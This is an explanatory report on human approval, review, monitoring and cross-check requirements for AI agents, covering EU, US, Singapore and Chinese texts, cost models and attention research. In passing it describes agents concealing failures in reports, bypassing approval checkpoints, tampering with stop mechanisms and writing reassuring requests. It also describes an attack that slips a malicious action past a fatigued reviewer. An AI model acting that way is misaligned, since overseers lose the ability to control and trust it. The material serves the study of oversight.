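# The Evidence for Human Review and Verification Requirements in AI Agent Governance

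## What AI agent rules ask people to check

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. For example, a system that reads a complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to software tools, stored memory and outside data. Because an agent can act before anyone has seen what it is about to do, governments and security agencies want people to approve some of its actions, review its results, or monitor it as it works and stop it if needed. These are forms of human oversight, which includes any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct, override or stop an AI system. Some oversight requirements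 are binding law, but most of those written specifically for agents are voluntary official recommendations.

Officials have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this lack of consensus but says agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents pursue loosely specified objectives and can sometimes create "sub-agents" for parts of a task. Chinese ministries define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's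 first policy framework for AI agents*. In all three descriptions, the system takes several steps in a row without a person directing each one, which matters for oversight.

### Reviewing one prediction and reviewing a chain of actions

Older rules on human review developed around systems that make one prediction at a time. For example, a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score, and a loan officer compares it with the applicant's file before deciding. The officer judges one score, with the evidence at hand, before the bank takes any action.

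Suppose a company tells an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent searches the database, decides what counts as a duplicate, merges some records, deletes others and reports that it has finished. If its rule for identifying duplicates was wrong, every later step will look consistent with that rule, and the final report may read well even though real customers are missing from the database. Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

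*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing finished outputs cannot reliably catch such errors, and that agents generate intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully read them. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for reading the steps, because its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and its reports may conceal failures. This is a position paper that draws on earlier studies to argue where oversight is likely to fail, and it does not measure how often oversight fails. Still, it is hard to dispute that a person reviewing an agent has to decide when to look and which of its many actions to check, in addition to making the judgment that reviewing a prediction requires.

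IMDA separates two properties that determine how much there is to look at. The action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions: an agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can write to it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how far people take part. IMDA distinguishes four levels of participation:

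- The agent proposes and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

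People in this field commonly distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed past a given point until a person decides. For example, an agent might find a flight and fill in the booking form, but it cannot pay until the traveller clicks to approve. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. An engineer might watch a dashboard while an agent restarts servers one by one, and stop it if the wrong one goes down. Neither term covers someone who reads the log the next morning, because by then it is too late to stop the agent's actions.

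Two human weaknesses recur in the official texts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion, or its failure to raise an alert, when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. For example, a recruiter might reject a candidate with a strong CV because the screening system gave a low score. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, most of them harmless. A programmer who has accepted forty routine file edits might then accept a deletion without reading the request. More approval requests give a person more chances to catch a harmful action, but they also increase the fatigue that causes people to miss one.

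### Five kinds of check, and what each assumes about the checker

The laws and guidance contain five kinds of requirements: approval before an action, output review, live monitoring with the power to stop, cross-checks, and audits of the oversight itself. All of them depend on certain things being true of the checker, and a rule can require those things without being able to make them true.

An approval checkpoint is a defined point at which an agent must stop until a person allows the action. It works if the person understands what the action will do, has the time and authority to refuse, and receives the request early enough to prevent the harm, and if the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint. To prevent such a bypass, the six agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when human approval is necessary. In one scenario from their guidance, an insider asks an update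 agent to install a security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access to the files. Someone who approved "install the patch" as a single task would also have approved the destruction of evidence, which is presumably why the agencies want any request to delete logs held in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

Output review is a person's check of an agent's finished work before anyone uses it. To judge whether the work is correct, the reviewer needs expertise in the subject or access to sources other than the output itself. IMDA gives the example of people who "vibe code", or have an agent write software from plain-language instructions, and may lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the result is robust. Output review can also catch only errors that are visible in the output. For example, if an agent emailed a copy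 of a spreadsheet to the wrong address while making it, a reviewer could not discover this by checking the spreadsheet.

Live monitoring requires speed and a stop mechanism that works. The person monitoring has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is complete. The six agencies acknowledge that agents' processes can outpace people's ability to monitor them, so malicious behaviour or fabricated content may go unnoticed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the second requirement interruptibility in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

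A cross-check is a second, separate check of the same item by another person or AI system. It is useful when the second checker catches mistakes that the first one missed. If both tend to miss the same mistakes because they had the same training, read the same misleading summary or run on the same underlying model, the second check adds less than the second checker's own record would suggest. It also matters whether the second checker already knows the first one's verdict, because it is easier to agree after seeing a colleague's signature.

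Auditors of human oversight check whether reviewers still catch problems. IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, which is the share of all reviewed items that people reject or change, and the time reviewers take to respond. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and very short response times may signal automation bias or fatigue. Both figures are easy to collect, but neither measures whether the decisions were right. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer rejects ten. The override rate is 1 percent whether the reviewer stopped all ten harmful requests or ten harmless ones. The catch rate is 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second, where all ten rejections are false alarms. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know the right answer for at least some items. One way is a seeded test, in which the auditor places known bad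 items among the real ones and counts how many the reviewer stops. IMDA does not list seeded tests among its examples.

Regulators could demand more evidence that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the EU's AI Act, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations of whether the oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a company has appointed an overseer and installed a stop button, but only an empirical evaluation would show whether the overseer presses the button at the right moment.

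### What the binding laws require

The oldest binding rule of general scope is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Of the five kinds, this is output review on request, after the decision. Article 22 covers an agent that rejects a credit application by itself, but not one that wipes a company's own server, because the article applies only to decisions about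 people.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee confirm whatever the system proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Supervisors also say that the person's involvement must be meaningful, with real authority to change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, returned to the subject in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper prompted by the spread of systems that make decisions with minimal human involvement. The paper is commentary and creates no duties.

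The EU AI Act of 2024 is more detailed but narrower. Its oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a category based on a system's intended purpose. The category includes some uses in education, hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration. The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that manages a calendar or writes software for an online shop normally is not, however much damage its permissions would allow it to do.

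Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. They must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*) and to halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

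For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to step in, an arrangement called a human on the loop. Readers often think it requires a human in the loop, but it does not require a person to approve each output or action before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but offer little on whether they can realistically do it at each decision point.

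The overseer must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output, which is an unusual requirement in a statute. The Act calls this tendency by its psychological name, automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice. Because the duty is to enable awareness, a provider who puts a clear warning in the instructions and offers a training module can fairly argue that it has complied, even if overseers accept wrong outputs as often as before. A regulator can inspect the warning far more easily than an overseer's state of mind, so enforcement may well focus on the warning.

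Paragraph 5 of Article 14 is the Act's strictest oversight rule and the only one that sets a number of checkers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person who only countersigns the first person's confirmation would not satisfy this requirement. The rule restricts only what people do with matches, so the system can produce any number of them. It combines an approval checkpoint with a cross-check.

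*Article 14* also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap, because authorities in those fields have the most reason to search for faces in a crowd. How widely the requirement applies will depend on how many national legislatures use the exemption.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use when they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Police who use a system to identify people in recorded footage as part of a targeted search need authorisation beforehand or within 48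 hours, with some exceptions. The duty on competence and support comes closest to the conditions that make a check effective. An employer that gives one untrained clerk 500 decisions an hour to oversee would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support, although the article sets no limit on workload.

As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards meant to support them were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment did not change the sentence on competent overseers,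 as the consolidated text of 27 July reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Some countries have started preparing. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on how to implement Article 14. For now, the GDPR remains the EU's only general rule on human review that applies.

No US federal statute gives people a general right to have a person review an AI system's decision, and state laws provide one only in some cases. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not an algorithm alone, to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will generally require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people to offer an opt-out. One way to avoid this requirement is to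 offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, went further, with a right to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment and housing, and human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, so anyone relying on that right would need to check the current statute. Like GDPR Article 22, all these provisions concern decisions about individuals and don't cover other agent errors, such as deleting the wrong files.

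### What the guidance for agents recommends

Guidance written for AI agents mostly sorts individual actions by the harm they could do, whereas the AI Act sorts systems by purpose. For example, the AI Act is unlikely to apply to a purchasing agent that is about to pay a supplier, but under Singapore's framework the payment is a clear case for human approval.

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It recommends approval checkpoints for four triggers:

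- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending a message or making a payment
- outlier behaviour, for example when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median
- boundaries that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a chosen amount

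An organisation can list in advance which actions are high-stakes or irreversible. Outlier behaviour is harder to use as a trigger for review because someone or something has to recognise it first, so this trigger depends on automated monitoring that works.

The six agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced on 1 May, recommends approval on similar grounds. The agencies say that operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that an agent should never carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Overall, the agencies are more cautious than Singapore. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to build in controls that stop agents from moving on to riskier ones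 by themselves. An organisation that followed this advice would need few approvals, because its agents would not have access to dangerous actions. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals after an incident involving an agent, and recommended keeping a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do.

Singapore's framework gives the most detail on the form of an approval request. It recommends that requests be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and that they state the risk of the action or a confidence score. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database, but for a complex plan it may be better to let the reviewer edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the reviewer to give a written reason before approving or rejecting. If the approval system fails or no supervisor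 can be reached, the framework recommends that the action be refused by default.

A case study from the technology company Tencent shows such advice implemented as settings in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent reads files without asking. It asks before editing them, and that permission lasts for one session. It also asks before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and the answer then holds permanently for that project or command. It explains complex commands in plain language. The lasting permission spares the programmer many interruptions, but it also covers commands that the programmer has not seen. CodeBuddy therefore checks for suspicious variations and asks again when, for example, a permitted command for fetching a web page arrives with a second command attached. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the detector misses such variations,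 which the case study does not report.

IMDA and the six agencies both recommend that AI systems do part of the checking. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents among its automated safeguards. The agencies recommend a secondary agent that tests new tasks against policy before execution, and redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. They also recommend that moderate-stakes actions require approval from several agents, and that high-stakes actions require both the agents' consensus and a person's approval. No person sees the moderate-stakes actions beforehand, so this check works only if the agents don't share the same blind spots. The agencies themselves describe scenarios in which agents accept one another's false outputs as true.

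The rules are less detailed about the power to stop an agent. The joint guidance calls for live monitoring and interruption during a task, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's case study on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure so that the agent cannot tamper with them. They see a parallel in a safety framework from TC260, China's cyber security standards committee, which calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations.

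The two texts differ on how to audit human oversight. IMDA's indicators measure the reviewers, and it suggests looking for individuals whose decisions deviate strongly from the norm. The six agencies recommend regularly testing whether the agent can get past its safeguards, including human-in-the-loop processes. An organisation that does only one kind of audit might misidentify the cause of a run of approvals, which could come from a tired reviewer or from an agent that has learned to write reassuring requests.

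China's text has a different legal character. On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly published "implementation opinions" on agents, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Point 6 divides decisions into those only users may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make autonomously. Users are to keep the right to know and the final say even over autonomous decisions, and agents may not exceed the user's authorisation. Point 10 calls for stronger "human-machine collaborative review", with the ability to intercept and block.

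The opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers or approve loans. It is also unclear whether a final say over an autonomous action means a veto beforehand or a right to undo it later, a difference that matters for payments and sent messages because they can be hard to undo. Point 11 adds a distinction by sector that resembles the EU's. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide which uses are allowed and apply filing requirements, testing and recalls, while everyday entertainment and office uses rely on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

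The opinions are policy, issued ahead of legislation. In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the Beijing lawyer Wang Xinrui describes them as a supporting document for the government's wider "AI+" programme, aimed at public bodies, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies. Wang expects later laws to consolidate the common legal issues. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* reports three further regulatory developments in July 2026, one of them on agents. In the same month, the secretariat of the standards committee issued a practice guide on deploying agents securely. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, PCPD (2026), drew on that guide for the checklist in an August leaflet, which disclaims any legal effect. A state-owned enterprise cannot lightly ignore a joint opinion from three central bodies, whatever its formal rank.

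Singapore's framework and the six agencies' guidance carry no penalties. IMDA describes its text as a living document of emerging best practices, and the agencies describe theirs as general material, not legal advice. Voluntary texts can still affect organisations when a buyer writes them into a contract or an investigator uses them to judge what a careful operator would have done. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points to US government procurement requirements and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's work on agent standards, and recommends that organisations build defensible records of how they reduced risk.

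### The texts compared

| Text | Kind of check | Trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Output review by a person, on request | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, under the contract or consent exception | Binding since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Live monitoring with power to stop; ability to override outputs; awareness of automation bias | Use of a high-risk system | Binding law; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
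| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Approval before action, with a cross-check by two people | A match from a remote biometric identification system | Binding law; applies from 2 December 2027; exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Assignment of competent, trained and supported overseers; monitoring by the deployer | A deployer's use of a high-risk system | Binding law; same dates as Article 14(1)–(4) |
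| California health insurance law | Decision by a qualified health professional | Refusal of care as medically unnecessary | Binding since January 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | Appeal to a human reviewer, as one alternative to an opt-out | A significant automated decision about a person | Binding; applies from January 2027 |
| IMDA framework, version 1.5 | Approval before action; automated monitoring, including by other agents; audits of reviewers | High stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour, user-defined boundaries | Voluntary |
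| Joint guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | All five kinds; audits test whether agents can bypass oversight | High impact, high cost of error or poor reversibility for human approval; moderate stakes for approval by several agents | Advisory |
| China's implementation opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs | User authorisation and final say; joint human-machine review and blocking | Decisions reserved for users or needing their authorisation; stricter regulation in sensitive sectors | Government policy; legislation expected |

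## When a check should reduce harm, in theory

A check on an AI agent is worthwhile if the losses it prevents are larger than the costs it adds. For one day of an agent's work, the comparison can be written as:

Net benefit = (H × c × L) − n × (r + d) − (n − H) × f × k

- *n* is the number of actions a person reviews, and *H* is the number of harmful ones among them.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of those harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
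- *L* is the average loss avoided by stopping one harmful action.
- *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time for one action, and *d* is the cost of making that action wait.
- *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, and *k* is the cost of one such false alarm.

Most of the difficulty is in the catch rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If any one of these fails completely, *c* is zero and the review has only downsides. False alarms are easy to forget because nobody reports them as incidents. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and asked experts to check the judgements. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted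 errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. One company has a person review every action for 20 seconds. Another has a person review only the 50 actions ranked riskiest, for a minute each. The example is invented, but its 14 percent catch rate is close to what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports for people approving commands, and its false alarm rate comes from *EduPanel*. The example assumes that a minute of anyone's time costs $1, a false alarm wastes five minutes, and delay costs nothing.

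| | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time per day | 5.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 2 | 1.6 (80 percent of them) |
| Catch rate | 14 percent | 60 percent |
| Harmful actions stopped per day | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| False alarms per day, at 10 percent | about 100 | about 5 |
| Daily cost | about $832 | about $74 |
| Loss per harmful action at which review pays for itself | about $2,970 | about $77 |

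Most of the advantage of the shorter list comes from the rise in the catch rate from 14 to 60 percent, which is a guess about what people do with more time and fewer requests. If the reviewer still caught only 14 percent, the shorter list would stop 0.22 harmful actions a day, slightly fewer than reviewing everything, though it would still take much less reviewing time. The example also doesn't show that less review is safer in itself. A company that gave every action a full minute and kept the 60 percent catch rate would stop 1.2 harmful actions a day, but the reviewing would take almost 17 hours.

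The result reverses if the company ranks risk badly. At a 60 percent catch rate, reviewing the 50 actions ranked riskiest stops more harmful actions than the full review only if those 50 include more than 23 percent of all harmful actions. A ranking no better than chance would include 5 percent of them, and the reviewer would stop 0.06 harmful actions a day.

Bad rankings are a realistic worry. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model score the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many ambiguous and disguised ones. The system had to send practically every safe action to a person to avoid letting any dangerous one through. Three AI "personas" that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. This disagreement suggests that a company may have trouble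 even defining a correct ranking, although the labels came from AI and not from people.

One remedy is to review some of the low-ranked actions as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In the main scenario, AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 percent of those flagged. When either rate fell to 60 percent, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. It makes sense that the result was the same for both rates, because an error must be both flagged and corrected, so the rates multiply. Adding ordinary review of other cases, which can find errors the AI did not flag, raised the number of jurisdictions to 24 or 25.

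A company can't determine from an agent's accuracy how much review the agent needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. Such a gap would arise if reviewers could single out one system's errors more easily than the other's.

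### How much to review

If all actions looked equally risky, there would be no ranking to use, and the question would be what share to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model for this case. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the rate at which errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is then:

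T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm *h* is greater than the review cost *r*, and none when it is smaller. If errors do spread and *h* is smaller than *r*, the cheapest policy can be to review only some actions and let the agent take a share *a* = (*r* − *h*) / (2β*h*) alone. For example, if β is 1.5 and *h* is 30 percent of *r*, the agent should take 78 percent of its actions alone and a person should review the rest.

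The model includes no harm from reviewed actions, so it assumes that reviewers catch everything. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) makes the same assumption in its formula for oversight costs, which adds a penalty for errors in steps the agent takes alone but none for errors that a reviewer misses. With a catch rate of *c*, reviewing an action avoids only *c* × *h* of harm. At a catch rate of 14 percent, the expected harm therefore has to be about seven times the review cost for a review to be worthwhile, even if errors do not spread.

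The catch rate may also depend on how much there is to review. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to decide when to hand a case to a person whose accuracy falls with workload. It outperformed methods that treat human accuracy as fixed. Turan applied the idea to approval requests, simulating a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw 64 percent of all actions.

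Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Also, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in a stream with 2 in 1,000. The simulation does show a weakness that an attacker could use. If the system sends 88 percent of routine actions for approval, an attacker who places one malicious action after 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40 percent of the time. If it sends 26 percent, the same attack fails, although an attacker who makes enough harmless requests still succeeds.

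### Long watches

Psychologists have studied declining attention since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers began to miss German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. They missed more skips after the first half hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts the drop in detection at about 10 percent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Shalev uses the word "drastically", which suggests a larger drop.

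A half-hour break restored performance, and a telephone call partway through did the same, at least for a time. A warning that an aircraft was entering a danger zone had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, adds that telling people how they were doing could also reduce or eliminate the decline. If these findings carry over to watching AI agents, companies should get more from giving the people who do it short shifts than from reminding them to stay alert.

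How well vigilance research carries over depends on the kind of check. Live monitoring is the closest match, because a line in a fast-moving log, like Mackworth's skips, is visible only for a moment. Security analysts already do similar work when they sift streams of mostly false alerts, which *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes as monotonous and demanding. An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the early experiments, found no decline in detection for signals that stay in view. Vigilance research therefore gives weak support to the claim that people get worse at approving requests over a session. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but habit or a wish to finish the task could explain that just as well as tired attention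 could.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. The images in such studies stay visible until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so this research fits approval requests and output review better than Mackworth's does. Experience does not prevent the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among those affected.

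Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such judgements, separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. A person who reviews an agent's requests and sees mostly harmless ones may therefore still be able to recognise a dangerous request but demand more evidence before refusing it. Extra training in recognising dangerous commands would not fix this shift in the criterion.

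Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering rather than to the criterion (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, breaks should help more than efforts to change what reviewers expect.

Harmful agent actions may well be rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used rates between 2 and 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in the worked example. The shift grows with the difference in prevalence, which suggests it would be larger for people reviewing agents' actions. However, it was smaller when people didn't get immediate feedback on each answer, and people who approve agents' actions seldom get it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even began to count more items as targets when targets became rare. Smaller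 studies also reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Reviewers probably miss harmful actions more often when they are rare, but these experiments don't justify applying the 30 percent figure to agent review.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. A company that uses seeded tests to measure its reviewers could therefore also be helping them catch more harmful actions while the tests run, but making them stop more harmless ones too.

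### The skills a supervisor loses

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave a different explanation for why supervisors fail, based on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely need it. But the operator has to take over when the process is already behaving unusually, which requires more skill than running it normally. Later generations of supervisors also lack the manual experience that the first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on.

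Operators also need current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone called in during an emergency has to act on minimal information. Keeping a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company uses a computer because its decisions are better than a person's, it is unclear how that person can judge which decisions to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

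This argument draws on earlier research and industrial experience and includes no new measurements of skill loss. The part about knowledge seems to apply well to agents. A programmer who no longer writes code will probably become slower at spotting a bad change, and one who has not followed an agent's last 40 steps will struggle to judge the next. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and add the risk that developers will train later models on the responses of overseers whose judgement has already declined.

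Bainbridge's point about taking over applies less well to AI agents. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, but a company can often pause an agent and let someone spend an hour reading its records. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. The problem is most serious for agents whose work can't wait, such as one defending a network during an attack. Bainbridge's remedies of regular hands-on work and simulator practice make sense for the people supervising these agents, although both take up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

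### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checkers, Ana and Ben, each miss 20 percent of harmful actions, and either of them can stop an action. Out of 100 harmful actions, Ana misses 20. If Ben's misses are independent of hers, he misses 20 percent of those, and 4 get through. If he catches only half of what Ana missed, 10 get through.

Ben's miss rate can be the same in both cases. If he misses 10 of the 20 actions that Ana missed and 10 of the 80 that she caught, his miss rate is still 20 percent. When both checkers have the miss rate *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets through is m² + ρ × m × (1 − m). At a miss rate of 20 percent, a correlation of 0.375 raises that share from 4 to 10 percent. Separate seeded tests can't measure this correlation, so both checkers have to take the same one.

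The rule for combining the two checkers' verdicts also matters. If each wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless actions, their errors are independent, and one objection is enough to stop an action, together they stop 19 percent of harmless actions. If both must object, that falls to 1 percent, but 36 percent of harmful actions get through, far more than either checker would miss alone.

Majority votes can fail as well. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. When 25 percent were cancerous, the majority did better than individuals. A majority helps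 only if its typical member is right more often than wrong, and the rarity of cancerous cells had led these students to miss more of them than they caught. Letting any one of seven people stop an action would avoid this problem, but if each person independently raised false alarms on 10 percent of harmless actions, together they would stop about half of those actions.

All these figures assume that people check as carefully when someone else is also checking as they do alone. Suppose Ana skims because Ben will look afterwards, and Ben skims because Ana has already looked. If each misses 45 percent of harmful actions, and their misses are still independent, about 20 percent get through, so the company is paying two people for the result one careful person would have given. If Ben signs whatever Ana passes, 45 percent get through, more than twice as many as when Ana worked carefully by herself.

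## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

In several experiments, researchers planted bad requests at approval checkpoints and measured how many of them people refused. The AI company Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before changing how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission.

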